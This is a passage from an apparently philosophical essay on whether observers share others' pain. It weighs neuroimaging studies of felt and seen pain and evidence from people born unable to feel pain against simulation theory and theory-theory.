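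The insula and cingulate seem to respond to many things besides pain. Krishnan and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which the front of the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate were among the regions most often active, whatever the task. Parts of the cingulate that supposedly encode pain also respond in people who have never been able to feel it. In *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific*, Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues (2016) recorded directly from 47 sites in the insula. Painful stimuli, vibrations, sounds and sights all produced electrical responses there, distributed in matching patterns across the insula.

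When a woman sees a hammer hit her friend's thumb, both are startled, attentive and upset. The overlap in their brain activity might therefore reflect these shared reactions rather than pain. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, a meta-analysis, compared scans of people responding to others' pain with scans of people responding to other unpleasant states. Both responses involved the front of the left insula and the middle of the cingulate. Pain produced more activity in several areas, including the insula on both sides, the cingulate and the primary somatosensory cortex, and no area responded more to the other states. Part of the response may therefore be specific to pain. But pictures of pain often show injured hands and feet, while other sad or disgusting pictures need not, and that alone might explain the somatosensory difference.

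Even if a brain region responded only to pain, overlap on an fMRI scan would not show that the same neurons respond to felt and seen pain. The scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing a great many neurons, and one group of cells in a voxel might respond to felt pain while a separate group responds to seen pain. In *The Anatomy of Suffering*, Zaki, Wager and colleagues (2016) point out that averaging can also hide real overlap. Among the motor cells researchers have recorded, about 10% respond both when the subject acts and when it watches the action, and about 90% respond only when it acts. Averaging could hide a small number of shared pain cells in the same way. Researchers recording from single cells in neurological patients found some in the anterior cingulate that responded both to heat on the patient's skin and to the sight of someone else receiving it,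 but there are hardly any other studies of this kind.

A region's role can also depend on what it is connected to. In *Different circuits for different pain*, Zaki, Ochsner and colleagues (2007) gave people painful heat and showed them videos of others getting injured. The insula and cingulate responded to both, but their activity correlated with that of different parts of the brain in each case.

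### Two patterns for felt and seen pain

Krishnan and colleagues looked at how activity is distributed over the whole brain instead of asking which regions are active. A pattern in their sense is a list of weights, one for each voxel. Multiplying each voxel's activity by its weight and adding up the results gives a single score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a is the activity in a voxel and w is its weight, which may be negative. If the pattern represents pain, the score should rise when pain gets worse but not when something merely upsetting happens. The Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern Wager and colleagues published in 2013, already met this standard fairly well. It distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth, from the memory of pain and from the distress of romantic rejection with more than 90% sensitivity and specificity.

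In the main study, 28 people received heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the left forearm or foot and rated how intense it was. In another session, they saw and rated pictures of injuries to other people's right hands and feet, at three levels of severity. The experimenters told them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. On average, people gave the pictures the same ratings as the heat.

The Neurologic Pain Signature distinguished the hottest from the mildest heat in every participant, but it did not increase with the severity of the injuries in the pictures. Krishnan and colleagues then used machine learning to find a second pattern, the Vicarious Pain Signature, that predicted participants' ratings of the pictures. They derived it from all the participants but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each person. It distinguished severe from mild injuries with 89%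 accuracy for hands and 100% for feet, but did no better than chance with heat. The weights of the two patterns were almost uncorrelated across 104,360 voxels (r = −0.03).

The pattern for felt pain relied most on the insula, the dorsal anterior cingulate and the secondary somatosensory cortex. The pattern for seen pain relied most on the amygdala, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the temporoparietal junction. The last three are parts of the mentalizing network, a set of regions that are active when people think about others' thoughts.

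Whole-brain patterns could hide a signal shared by both kinds of pain in the insula and cingulate, where researchers most expect to find one. Krishnan and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the parts of those two regions that responded to both kinds of pain. The figures below show how often a pattern derived from those parts distinguished high from low intensity, where 50% is chance.

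| Region | Felt pain, from a felt-pain pattern | Seen pain, from a seen-pain pattern | Either kind, from the other's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the insula | 89% | 71% | Under 54% |
| Dorsal anterior cingulate | 75% | 57% (not reliably above chance) | Under 54% |

In a further test, a classifier used the scans to distinguish heat on the arm from heat on the foot with 93% accuracy, and it distinguished pictures of hands from pictures of feet equally well. It relied on the somatosensory areas that have a map of the body to classify heat, but on medial prefrontal, cingulate and motor areas to classify pictures. Although the participants were trying to imagine the injury on a particular part of their own body, the area that normally represents sensations in that part showed no sign of the imagined injury.

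Krishnan and colleagues tested some more mundane explanations for their results. Removing the visual cortex from the vicarious pattern made little difference. Swapping the pattern's left and right halves also made little difference; they tried this because the heat was on the left and the pictured injuries were on the right. The vicarious pattern did not correlate with patterns for romantic rejection or for unpleasant pictures in general. In a second study of 28 people, the Neurologic Pain Signature responded to pressure on the thumbnail with 71% accuracy, so it is not simply a pattern for heat.

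The result has a weakness, because viewing any picture lowers the signature's score. Pictures activate visual and other areas with negative weights, and if severe injuries activated those areas more than mild ones did, this could cancel out a small rise in the areas with positive weights. The tests inside the insula and cingulate make that less likely, but seen pain was hard to decode there, so those tests had less signal to detect.

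### What the instruction to imagine implies

Krishnan's participants did roughly what the passer-by does when she hears over the phone about a crushed finger and pictures the door closing on her own. Goldman would call this high-level mindreading. Earlier experiments had found more activity in the insula, cingulate and somatosensory cortex when people imagined pain this way, so Krishnan and colleagues chose the method as the most likely to show activity shared with felt pain. If imagining pain used the pain system in something like the usual way, the response of the Neurologic Pain Signature should have increased as the injuries got worse.

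The participants' ratings rose with the severity of the injuries and on average matched their ratings of real heat, but the signature stayed flat. This is a problem for simulationists who say that imagining an injury reuses the pain system, because the participants must have judged severity from something other than a graded response in the signature. It also bears on Spaulding's point that a mirrored response is weaker than the real one and needs scaling up, since the signature showed no response to scale up.

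Goldman can reply, however, that he had already assigned high-level mindreading to the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, roughly where the vicarious pattern appeared. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that we understand others' pain through processes for representing mental states. But theory-theorists and simulationists both expect such processes, and activity in those regions doesn't show whether someone is applying generalisations about injuries or imagining having one. Goldman would have to give up the idea that the imagined state resembles pain at the neural level. It would then be unclear why the state counts as a simulation of pain on definitions that require resemblance or reuse of the same system.

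The main study's evidence on low-level mindreading is less clear. Mirroring is supposed to start automatically at the sight of an injury, and the participants saw many injuries, so the absence of mirroring from the signature counts against low-level mindreading. But people told to imagine might respond differently from people who simply look, and the instruction might have produced much of the activity in the mentalizing regions.

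Krishnan and colleagues had data from 15 people who only watched another person's pain and also received electric shocks to the ankle themselves. The Neurologic Pain Signature responded more to the shock than to the sight of pain in all 15. The vicarious pattern responded more to the sight of pain on average, but it distinguished the sight of pain from the shock in only 73% of cases, which could be chance with so few people. These results show that watching pain is very unlike being shocked, but not whether the signature responds slightly more when the observed pain is severe than when it is mild, as mirroring would require.

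The task was also an odd test of pain attribution, because the participants imagined their own injuries and did not have to decide what another person was feeling. They may have stopped before the last of Goldman's three stages. The people in the pictures also gave no reports against which to check the ratings.

### Shared patterns and the ingredients of pain

Corradi Dell’Acqua, Hofstetter and Vuilleumier (2011) had used the same kind of analysis in *Felt and Seen Pain Evoke the Same Local Patterns of Cortical Activity*. They scanned 28 women during pain in one hand and while the women saw other people's hands in pain. Felt and seen pain did produce similar spatial patterns of activity in the front of the insula on both sides. They also found similar patterns in the middle of the right insula and the middle of the cingulate when they analysed selected regions.

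In the front of the insula, though, the pattern for felt pain also resembled the one for unpleasant pictures that showed no pain. A commentary, *Fine-grained analysis of shared neural circuits between perceived and observed pain* (2012), concludes from the experiment that only the middle of the insula and of the cingulate share information about pain as such. This matters greatly for Goldman's account, because if the observer shares only a general unpleasantness with the other person, she can learn from introspection at most that something bad is happening. She would need to know what hammers do to thumbs to work out that it is pain and not disgust.

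Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*, then compared several kinds of unpleasantness, both felt and observed, in 19 people. They made the pain and the disgust equally unpleasant. According to Zaki and colleagues' summary, the right front of the insula had separate patterns for felt pain, seen pain, felt disgust, seen disgust and so on, while the left front of the insula and the cingulate responded in much the same way to all of them. A theory of shared pain needs a pattern common to one's own pain and other people's but absent from disgust and unfairness, and neither result shows such a pattern.

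Krishnan and colleagues searched 181,129 small patches of the brain for a pattern shared by both kinds of pain. When they used the pattern for one kind to predict ratings of the other, even the best patch explained under 2% of the variation, and no result survived correction for the number of tests. They accept that there may be some overlap, but think it is too weak to represent pain. They also admit that a method designed to find shared patterns might find more, because theirs looked for whatever best predicted each kind of pain separately.

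Zaki and colleagues think the question "Is empathic pain really pain?" is badly posed. Their agreement carries some weight because the group included both Singer, whose experiment had suggested that observers share pain, and Wager, whose signature had not shown this. They break pain down into ingredients, such as its location, strength and crushing or aching quality, the discomfort, the arousal, the shift of attention and the urge to rub the sore place. Most of these also occur without pain. A person doing difficult sums is aroused, and someone tapped on the shoulder can tell where the tap was. It is therefore more useful to ask which ingredients the observer shares with the sufferer.

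To find out what observers share with the person in pain, researchers have proposed measuring a brain pattern's "tuning curve", meaning how strongly it responds to each of a long list of things. The list would include pressure, heat, stomach pain, the threat of pain, disgusting pictures, losing money and mental arithmetic. Where possible, participants would both feel the painful items and observe others feeling them. A pattern that responds to seen pain, felt pain and the threat of pain, but not to disgust or lost money, would be evidence that observers share the unpleasantness peculiar to pain. One that also responds to arithmetic would be evidence of little more than shared arousal.

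This approach may also explain why the pattern studies disagree. Researchers who found separate patterns had usually asked people how intense the pain was, which draws attention to its sensory side, while those who found overlap had usually asked how unpleasant it was. A pattern based on the intensity of heat on a forearm could easily miss a general unpleasantness that the observer shares. Zaki and colleagues therefore suggest comparing seen pain with pain in the gut, which is hard to locate, and deriving patterns from felt and seen pain together. The explanation is plausible, but they also note that people's ratings of intensity and unpleasantness are often closely correlated, so changing the question may not change the pattern much.

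### Michael and Fardo's objections

De Vignemont and Jacob based part of their account of empathy on these scans, including their conjecture that the observer attributes the pain to someone else because she lacks a matching bodily sensation. Michael and Fardo argue in *What (if anything) is shared in pain empathy?* that she doesn't need this mismatch to work out whose pain it is, because the process starts when she perceives or learns that someone else is in pain. They add that what she knows about the other person affects how strongly she responds, which suggests that she has that person in mind from the start.

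This objection fits Singer's experiment well, because the volunteer knew from the signal who was being hurt. It is less decisive for an observer who walks into a room and starts to feel somebody's distress before she has worked out what is going on, because she might have to find out whether the bad feeling is her own. But this would be rare, and de Vignemont and Jacob meant their mechanism to cover ordinary empathy.

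Michael and Fardo also ask why only the affective component should be shared. De Vignemont and Jacob argue that the sensory component represents the observer's own body and would turn her attention to herself. But her affective state represents how she herself is doing, so by the same reasoning she shouldn't share that either. The volunteers in Singer's experiment saw a signal instead of an injured hand, so Michael and Fardo are not surprised that brain areas that map the body did not become more active. They also cite a study by Roth-Hanania and colleagues, in which babies who at eight months touched the part of their own body that matched someone else's sore spot were more likely than others to help or comfort people in pain at 16 months. On de Vignemont and Jacob's scheme, this touching looks like contagious pain, yet it came before concern for others.

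De Vignemont and Jacob hold, conversely, that contagious pain is mainly sensory. Michael and Fardo know of no evidence for this, and point out that people who catch fear or sadness from others catch the feeling itself. Krishnan's later results make the claim harder to support, because imagining an injury to one's own hand didn't activate the brain's map of the body the way heat did. Imagining such an injury is close to what the six-year-old sister does when she watches her baby brother's injection, but the comparison isn't exact, since the participants may have felt nothing like her dread of the needle.

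Michael and Fardo's last objection is that the so-called pain matrix may respond to anything salient, and they use this to give a different account of what the observer shares. If Jim hurts his hand, the injury grabs his attention, and if Sue takes his perspective, it grabs hers too. They would then share an object of attention but need not share any feeling. The scans of the insula and cingulate fit this account as well as they fit de Vignemont and Jacob's. Avenanti's result is harder to explain this way, because a needle is salient to the whole person, while the drop in readiness was limited to one muscle.

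### Pain known from a story

Unlike pictures and pinpricks, a written story doesn't show the observer a damaged body, so any response to it must come from understanding the words. In *Distinct roles of the ‘Shared Pain’ and ‘Theory of Mind’ networks*, Bruneau, Pluta and Saxe (2012) scanned 41 people while they read stories of about 47 words each. In one, Joe slides for the ball in a soccer game, catches his cleat in the grass, breaks his ankle and tears the ligaments. In another, John proposes marriage and his girlfriend turns him down. Each painful story had a painless version, in which Joe gets the ball and runs on or the girlfriend says yes. Another set of stories involved false beliefs, including one in which a student weeps because her professor has mixed up her exam result with someone else's.

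About half the readers rated how much pain or suffering the character felt, and the others tried to imagine how the character felt. To locate the pain regions and the mentalizing regions beforehand, Bruneau and colleagues scanned a separate group while they received or watched electric shocks, or read about beliefs.

Stories of physical pain activated the regions that respond to witnessed pain. They produced more activity in the insula on both sides and in the middle of the cingulate than matched stories without pain. The left insula responded selectively to physical pain, and responded no differently to a refused proposal than to an accepted one. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex responded more to emotional suffering than to happy endings, but no more to a broken ankle than to a successful tackle. The middle of the cingulate and the thalamus responded to both kinds of suffering, possibly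 because both kinds of story upset the reader.

The secondary somatosensory cortex responded to stories about physical events whether or not the events were painful, so its activity may reflect readers imagining bodily sensations in general, such as sliding across grass. The responses to text were also small. In the insula, cingulate and somatosensory regions, activity fell below its resting level for every kind of story except physical pain. Bruneau and colleagues suggest that reading may evoke weaker responses than watching, or that readers differ in how vividly they imagine what they read. Their method may also have made the measured responses smaller, because they used the same regions for everyone although people's brains don't line up perfectly.

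An earlier experiment by Gu and Han, which Bruneau and colleagues discuss, used phrases about pain only one or two Chinese characters long. These activated the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex but not the cingulate, perhaps because such short phrases give the reader little to picture. Among readers of the longer stories, those told to imagine the protagonist's feelings showed more activity in the left insula for all the stories, and in the right insula especially for physical pain. But those told only to rate the pain also responded to it, so the response doesn't depend on being told to empathise.

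Most of the mentalizing regions, by contrast, showed no extra activity for a broken ankle. The temporoparietal junction even responded more to painless physical stories than to painful ones. This is compatible with the pattern Krishnan and colleagues found for seen pain, which relied partly on the same region, because a region can carry information in how its activity is distributed without becoming more active on average. Asking people to imagine injuries on their own bodies may also have brought in regions that they don't otherwise use to judge a broken ankle. Bruneau and colleagues note that photographs of injured body parts don't usually activate the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, although watching a live person receive a shock does.

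A theory-theorist would naturally say that people in the story experiment understand the sentence about Joe's ankle, judge that he is in pain, and then respond to that judgement. A simulationist can say that readers picture the ankle and use their response to decide how bad the pain is. The experiment can't show whether a stronger response in the insula leads people to judge pain more severe, because only one of the two groups rated the pain, and the instruction to that group didn't encourage them to imagine it. The experiment also doesn't show that text evokes a response specific to pain in the insula, because it measured average activity, and a torn ligament is both more alarming and more bodily than a refused proposal.

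The division between bodily pain and emotional suffering appears early. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy*, a review, reports that Richardson and colleagues found separate brain responses to other people's bodily feelings and to their mental states in children as young as three. Adults don't always show it. Immordino-Yang and colleagues played people detailed documentaries about others' physical and emotional pain, then scanned them while reminding them of each story, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of pain in the insula or dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Bruneau and colleagues suggest this may be because long, vivid films stir stronger feelings than a few sentences do, or because people remembering one of several documentaries mix them up.

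### Electrodes in the brain and the dispute in 2026

Some of the newer evidence comes from patients with epilepsy who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity* describes seven such patients who watched short clips of a woman in pain and rated how much it hurt her. Some clips showed only her face, and others showed a belt slapping her hand. Activity in the insula tracked the ratings from clip to clip, at some sites only for faces, at some only for hands, and at others for both. The timing of the response depended on the hand's movement in the hand clips and on the shape of the face in the face clips.

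These patients were judging someone else's pain, and it is unclear whether Krishnan's participants were. The separate sites also fit the Bayesian account's division between what a face shows about pain and what an event shows about it. The sites that respond to both are one place where the brain might combine the two. But recordings taken while a patient watches someone else can't show that the same sites produce the patient's own pain. Without that evidence, a site that tracks the severity of a slap could as easily be part of a theory as part of a simulation.

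*Intracranial EEG signals disentangle multi-areal neural dynamics of vicarious pain perception* reports that when people saw others in pain, slow rhythmic activity in the beta band became stronger in the anterior cingulate and weaker in the front of the insula and the amygdala. An fMRI scan that shows both the insula and the cingulate as active misses this difference, which is a reason not to treat the two regions as one empathy system.

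Researchers using fMRI still find similar patterns for felt and seen pain. *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses* (2026) reports such similarity in the insula and cingulate of 54 people who had practised either loving-kindness meditation or muscle relaxation. The front of the right insula also showed similar patterns when people fearfully awaited a painful stimulus and when they watched someone else await one. We would expect the similarity to extend to fear if the shared part is general unpleasantness or alarm. Lonelier people felt less empathy although their brain responses were intact, so a shared pattern doesn't even guarantee that the observer feels much for the other person.

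*Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* describes shared representations as a former consensus that now faces two challenges. Some critics accept that the responses are shared but think they represent arousal or negative feeling instead of pain. Others deny that there are shared representations of pain at all. Defenders can cite experiments in which drugs or placebo painkillers weaken people's responses both to their own pain and to others', though a placebo may also make people less anxious in general. The first criticism has better support than the second. Several groups have found some similarity between brain responses to felt and seen pain, but Krishnan and colleagues could not predict the strength of one from the pattern of the other, and the clearest shared patterns also occur with disgust, unfairness or fear.

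Finer recordings could show whether the same cells respond to both kinds of pain, but not whether people need those cells to judge that someone else is hurt. Testing that requires switching the cells off. Zaki and colleagues mention that researchers have done something like this in rodents, where deactivating the cingulate reduced the animals' reactions to another's pain. A rat that freezes less when its neighbour gets a shock is less distressed, but it may still know just as well that its neighbour is hurt.

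## People born unable to feel pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can break a bone or lean on a hot stove without feeling pain. Shock MD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), a post on a medical weblog, describes them as otherwise normal in body and mind. They can feel touch, although some can't feel temperature. In some patients the thin nerve fibres that carry signals from injured tissue are missing, and in others a mutation disables a sodium channel that the signal depends on. Gerrans's *Pain suffering and the self* (2024) quotes a report of a woman who felt so little pain that she often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury.

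If people judge others' pain by running their own pain systems, someone who has never felt pain should judge it poorly. The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* applies the same reasoning to people born without arms, who should do badly at any task that depends on simulating arm movements. The neurologist Nicolas Danziger, who led two studies of people with congenital insensitivity to pain, told Medical Xpress (2009) that these people offer a unique opportunity to test whether empathy works by mirroring.

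This test is limited, however, because the patients may still have all the brain machinery that other people use when something hurts. Their fault is in the nerves outside the brain, as The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) points out. A simulationist who thinks this machinery is ready from birth to respond to the sight of an injury would expect patients to resonate normally. One who thinks children learn to resonate by seeing their own injuries while they hurt would expect patients not to resonate at all. Patients who judge pain well would therefore refute the claim that an observer must have felt pain at some time. But unless their brains also fail to respond to the sight of an injury, they would not refute the claim that an observer must resonate.

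It can also be hard to establish who has the condition. According to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, a clinical reference, doctors have no agreed criteria for diagnosing it. They have to see a conscious person of normal intelligence fail to react to something that most people could hardly bear. The reference mentions children who were wrongly diagnosed with it because the stimulus was too mild.

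### Words, faces and filmed accidents

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) asked 12 patients to judge other people's pain and compared them with people who feel pain normally. To confirm that the patients were insensitive to pain, the researchers first pricked them at length, pinched them, pressed hard on them and applied temperatures of 0 and 50°C to their limbs and faces. None of the 12 grimaced, pulled away or felt any discomfort.

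The participants then rated how painful briefly described situations would be for themselves and for someone else, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The situations included having a tooth drilled without a painkiller and getting a mosquito bite. The participants also judged pain from facial expressions and rated video clips of accidents from a website of amateur mishaps. In the clips, a boxer badly strains his ankle, a gymnast falls from the horizontal bar and a woman pitches forward on a treadmill. The clips included no cries and didn't show the victims' faces.

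| What the participants judged | What they had to go on | Patients compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined situations | A short description | No difference |
| Faces | The expression | Very similar readiness to see pain |
| Filmed accidents | The accident alone | Lower and more variable ratings, with weaker unpleasant feelings |

The participants also filled in a questionnaire on emotional empathy, which measures how far someone tends to feel what other people feel. Patients and controls had similar scores. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but the controls' scores were unrelated to how much pain they saw.

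Danziger, Prkachin and Willer conclude that people don't need a normal experience of pain to recognise it in others or to feel empathy for them. They contrast their patients with the hero of Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, who is born unable to feel pain and becomes a skilled and unfeeling surgeon. The results are strong evidence against the idea that people can attribute pain only by mirroring, at least if mirroring requires having felt pain oneself. They also count against Adam Smith's claim about our brother on the rack, if imagining his agony means reviving something one has felt.

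The link with empathy scores is weak evidence because it comes from only 12 people. In a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.87. If the link is real, empathic patients may use their own distress to gauge the other person's pain. They may also pay closer attention to people who might be suffering, or be more willing to give high ratings to anything sad.

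### Why silent accidents are harder

A patient who gives the drilled tooth the same rating as everyone else but underrates the gymnast's fall has some knowledge of what hurts, but it is uneven. The child-scientist version of theory-theory predicts roughly this pattern. People often complain about dentists, so a child who can't feel pain can still learn how bad drilling is. Nobody tells her how much it hurts to land on her hip from a particular height, whereas an ordinary viewer can judge from her own falls.

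If Luca Barlassina's account of disgust is extended to pain, it predicts that the patients would have trouble with faces but manage well with events. The results were the opposite, at least for events shown on film. Goldman's hybrid account does slightly better because it predicts trouble with seen injuries, but it also predicts trouble with faces. Goldman could reply that the patients can still mirror the distress in a face because they have felt other kinds of distress. That would explain the result, but he would be using that same result to decide which parts of the observer's response count as mirroring pain.

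Patients may also have made an egocentric error, judging other people's pain by their own experience. A man who has often fallen without pain might watch the gymnast and assume, without quite noticing, that it can't hurt much. When he rated the descriptions, he had to answer once for himself and once for other people, which would have reminded him that the two differ, but he had no such reminder when he watched the clips. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by giving patients the same reminder before they watch.

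In another explanation, resonance has a larger role. Ordinary viewers wince at the treadmill accident and may use the wince to judge how bad it was. The patients had weaker unpleasant feelings during the clips, so they had less feeling to base a judgment on. That would support the claim that resonance causes some attributions without being necessary for them. But someone who judges that an accident hurt only a little has less reason to be upset by it, and the experiment can't show whether the judgment or the feeling came first.

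People born without arms are a similar case. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* reports that they recognise mimed hand actions as efficiently as other people do, although they can't covertly imitate them. They do worse when viewing conditions are bad. If pain attribution works the same way, an observer can rely on knowledge when there is plenty of evidence, and her own bodily response starts to matter when there is little. A silent clip of a fall gives little evidence, as does a faint grimace, and it would be useful to know how patients who can't feel pain judge faint grimaces.

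Danziger and his colleagues write that without such a response people may greatly underestimate the pain of others. The patients gave lower ratings than the controls, but nobody asked the boxer how much his ankle hurt, so calling the lower ratings underestimates assumes that the controls were right.

### Normal brain responses to unfamiliar pain

Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron then looked for resonance directly by scanning 13 patients and 13 controls with fMRI in *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009). They showed them pictures of injuries to parts of the body, such as a finger caught in a pair of shears, and in a separate experiment faces in pain. They asked everyone to imagine how the person in the picture felt. They expected the patients to have weaker responses in the front of the insula and the middle of the cingulate, which usually respond to others' pain. They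 also expected the patients to make more use of midline brain regions that are active when people take someone else's point of view.

The insula and cingulate responded much the same way in the patients as in the controls, contrary to the first prediction. "We were expecting a huge difference between the two groups," Danziger says in the Science News article *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*.

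The results fit the prediction about the midline regions better. Patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in response to injured body parts, and in the posterior cingulate in response to faces. Controls showed neither correlation. Danziger thinks empathy is "far from automatic" for patients, who have to work at it by imagining what the other person is going through.

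This contrast is shaky because each group had only 13 people. Even if the correlation were 0.7 among the patients and zero among the controls, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance on the usual test. The researchers also told everyone to imagine the other person's feelings, so the scans can't show what happens in patients' brains when they merely look.

Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, also reports that bodily arousal rose with activity in the insula and cingulate in the controls but not in the patients. The same brain response therefore seems to have had less effect on the patients' bodies. Zaki and colleagues may partly have this in mind when they write that such patients have "blunted responses to empathic pain". That description fits the film-clip and arousal results much better than the insula scans.

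### What the response in the insula means

A theory-theorist can say that the patients use inference where other people use resonance. They know that shears hurt fingers, work out that this person is suffering, and that thought then activates the insula from the top down. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, consider this explanation plausible. It fits the patients' normal ratings of described situations, but it fits the empathy scores less well. If patients relied on inference, those who knew more about injuries should judge pain better, but the best predictor that Danziger's teams found was how strongly a patient tends to feel other people's emotions. Activity in the midline regions doesn't settle the question here, just as it didn't in Krishnan's study.

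A simulationist can answer that the patients do resonate with other people's pain, but only with its affective component. They have never felt physical pain, but they have grieved and felt left out, and the insula and cingulate are active in those experiences too. Jarrett suggests that the patients drew on such experiences when they saw someone hurt. Gerrans argues that these patients keep the circuitry for distress and that thinking about someone else's pain can activate it, even though signals from their own bodies never do.

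This explanation fits the 2006 results fairly well. A face in pain shows distress, which the patient can share because she has been distressed herself. When a gymnast falls with her face out of sight, the patient has to imagine the distress, and more empathic patients do so more readily. But like any account on which observers share only unpleasantness, this one needs some theory to identify the other person's state as pain. Gerrans also says that patients feel distress when they look at pictures of injuries. Some surely do, but the patients in 2006 felt less distress than the controls while watching accidents.

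Both explanations assume that activity in the insula and cingulate is related to suffering. Michael and Fardo suspect that these regions respond to anything that grabs attention. If they are right, the patients' scans looked normal because an injured finger is as striking to them as to anyone, and the controls' scans weren't evidence of shared pain.

Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, tested this for pain in a person's own body. "Pain matrix" usually means the brain regions, including the thalamus, insula and anterior cingulate, that respond when something hurts. The researchers scanned two people who could not feel pain because of a mutation in the gene for the sodium channel Nav1.7, and four controls of similar age. They pricked each person 24 times on the back of the right hand with a tip 0.2 mm wide, pressing for a second with about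 the force of a 47-gram weight.

Both groups felt the pricks about equally strongly, with average ratings of 4.6 out of 10 for the two pain-free people and 4.4 for the controls. All the controls also found the pricks painful, rating the pain at 3.2 out of 10 on average, while the pain-free people felt no pain. Yet the pain matrix responded in both pain-free people, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in the matrix as a whole or in any of the four regions they checked separately.

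With two people in one group and four in the other, only a very large difference could have been reliable, so the comparison between groups is weak evidence. The individual results are more informative, because each of the two pain-free people showed clear activity in regions that many researchers treat as a sign of pain. One therefore can't infer pain from such activity alone, though the regions may still contribute to pain. Salomons and colleagues compared how active whole regions were, and a finer pattern inside them, like the ones Krishnan and colleagues looked for, might still have distinguished a painful prick from a painless one. The insula of someone who has never felt pain may also have developed other uses. Braboszcz and colleagues raise this possibility about the patients Danziger scanned, and it applies equally here.

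Still, the attention explanation is the best supported of the three, because only it predicts that the same brain regions will respond when people who can't feel pain feel a prick and when they only see an injury. If it is right, the 2009 scans don't show whether the patients resonated. Danziger says that mirroring might happen elsewhere, such as in the amygdala, which his team couldn't measure because nearby bone disturbs the signal. The behavioural results from 2006 are therefore firmer evidence. They show that people can judge many pains without having felt any, but they don't establish that these people lack resonance.

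### Pain in a limb one has never had

Aziz-Zadeh, Sheng and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Otherness*, studied a woman in nearly the reverse situation. She could feel pain, but had never felt it in a hand or foot because she was born without arms or legs. When she saw pain in body parts she lacks, her insula and secondary somatosensory cortex were active, but her primary somatosensory cortex, which maps the body, was not.

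This is what de Vignemont and Jacob would expect of someone who shares how bad a pain is without locating it on her own body. Her secondary somatosensory cortex was also active, so a review that Gerrans quotes goes too far in saying that pain in a missing limb activates only regions for emotional empathy. That activity doesn't show that she simulated a sensation in a foot she doesn't have, because the same region responded in people in Bruneau's study who read stories about bodily events, whether or not anyone got hurt. She is also only one person, and she knows what pain is like from her own back and face.

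People who lose sensation as adults may be a better comparison in one respect, because they remember pain. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, a 2025 study, found that people with spinal injuries respond differently to other people's pain, and it tentatively attributes this to weaker direct mirroring. But many of them live with constant pain, and their brains have reorganised since the injury, so one can't tell how much of the difference is due to the loss of sensation and how much to the constant pain.

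### The patients' concept of pain

In the second stage of Goldman's account, the observer introspects her own response and classifies it as pain. It isn't obvious that someone who has never been in pain could do this. Suppose a patient sees the car door close on the stranger's finger and has some inner response. If that response is only general alarm, an ordinary passer-by couldn't identify it as pain by introspection either.

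Suppose instead that her response does resemble pain. She has had it only when other people got hurt, so she has never had a reason to call it "pain". She could learn that she gets this feeling when someone else is hurting, and then use it to judge how badly, much as a man with a bad knee uses its aching to predict rain. Her judgement would then rest on a theoretical generalisation about how her feelings correlate with other people's, so Goldman's second stage would have become an inference.

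Goldman could reply that people are born able to classify pain and need no practice, so someone who first felt it at 32 would recognise it straight away. *Tension-type headache as the unique pain experience of a patient*, a case report, describes a woman with congenital insensitivity who first felt pain at that age, having injured herself many times as a child without feeling any. Three weeks after her younger brother died in a car accident, she felt an enormous weight on both sides of the top of her head. According to the extract in Dolor (2005), a weblog about pain, it hurt so much that she couldn't concentrate on her work. Paracetamol and aspirin didn't help, and the headache faded within two weeks. She has had no other physical pain.

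She called it pain, apparently without difficulty, as Goldman would predict if the classification is inborn. But she was an adult who had heard all her life that a headache is a horrible feeling in the head that stops people working and makes them take medicine, so she could have worked out what it was. Like the migraine patients de Vignemont and Jacob discuss, she may also have had a working affective component of pain to simulate with.

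Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Case Report*, describe a second woman with the condition, who developed pain from nerve damage after fracturing her pelvis. They asked her to rate its intensity on a numerical scale. Most people rate a pain by comparing it with others they have had, but she could compare hers only with what she had heard or read. Wheeler and colleagues later expanded their report to discuss what the concept of pain means when a person with congenital insensitivity uses it.

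Most patients never have such an episode, yet they still talk about pain. They probably use the kind of concept David Lewis described, in which pain is the state that injuries usually cause, that anaesthetics prevent, and that makes people cry out and want it to stop. With this concept they can rank a drilled tooth as more painful than a mosquito bite. It is also a concept of pain and not just of injury. The questionnaire specified that the dentist used no painkiller, which matters only to someone who knows that the same drilling can hurt or not hurt. The patients also recognised pain in faces without seeing any injury.

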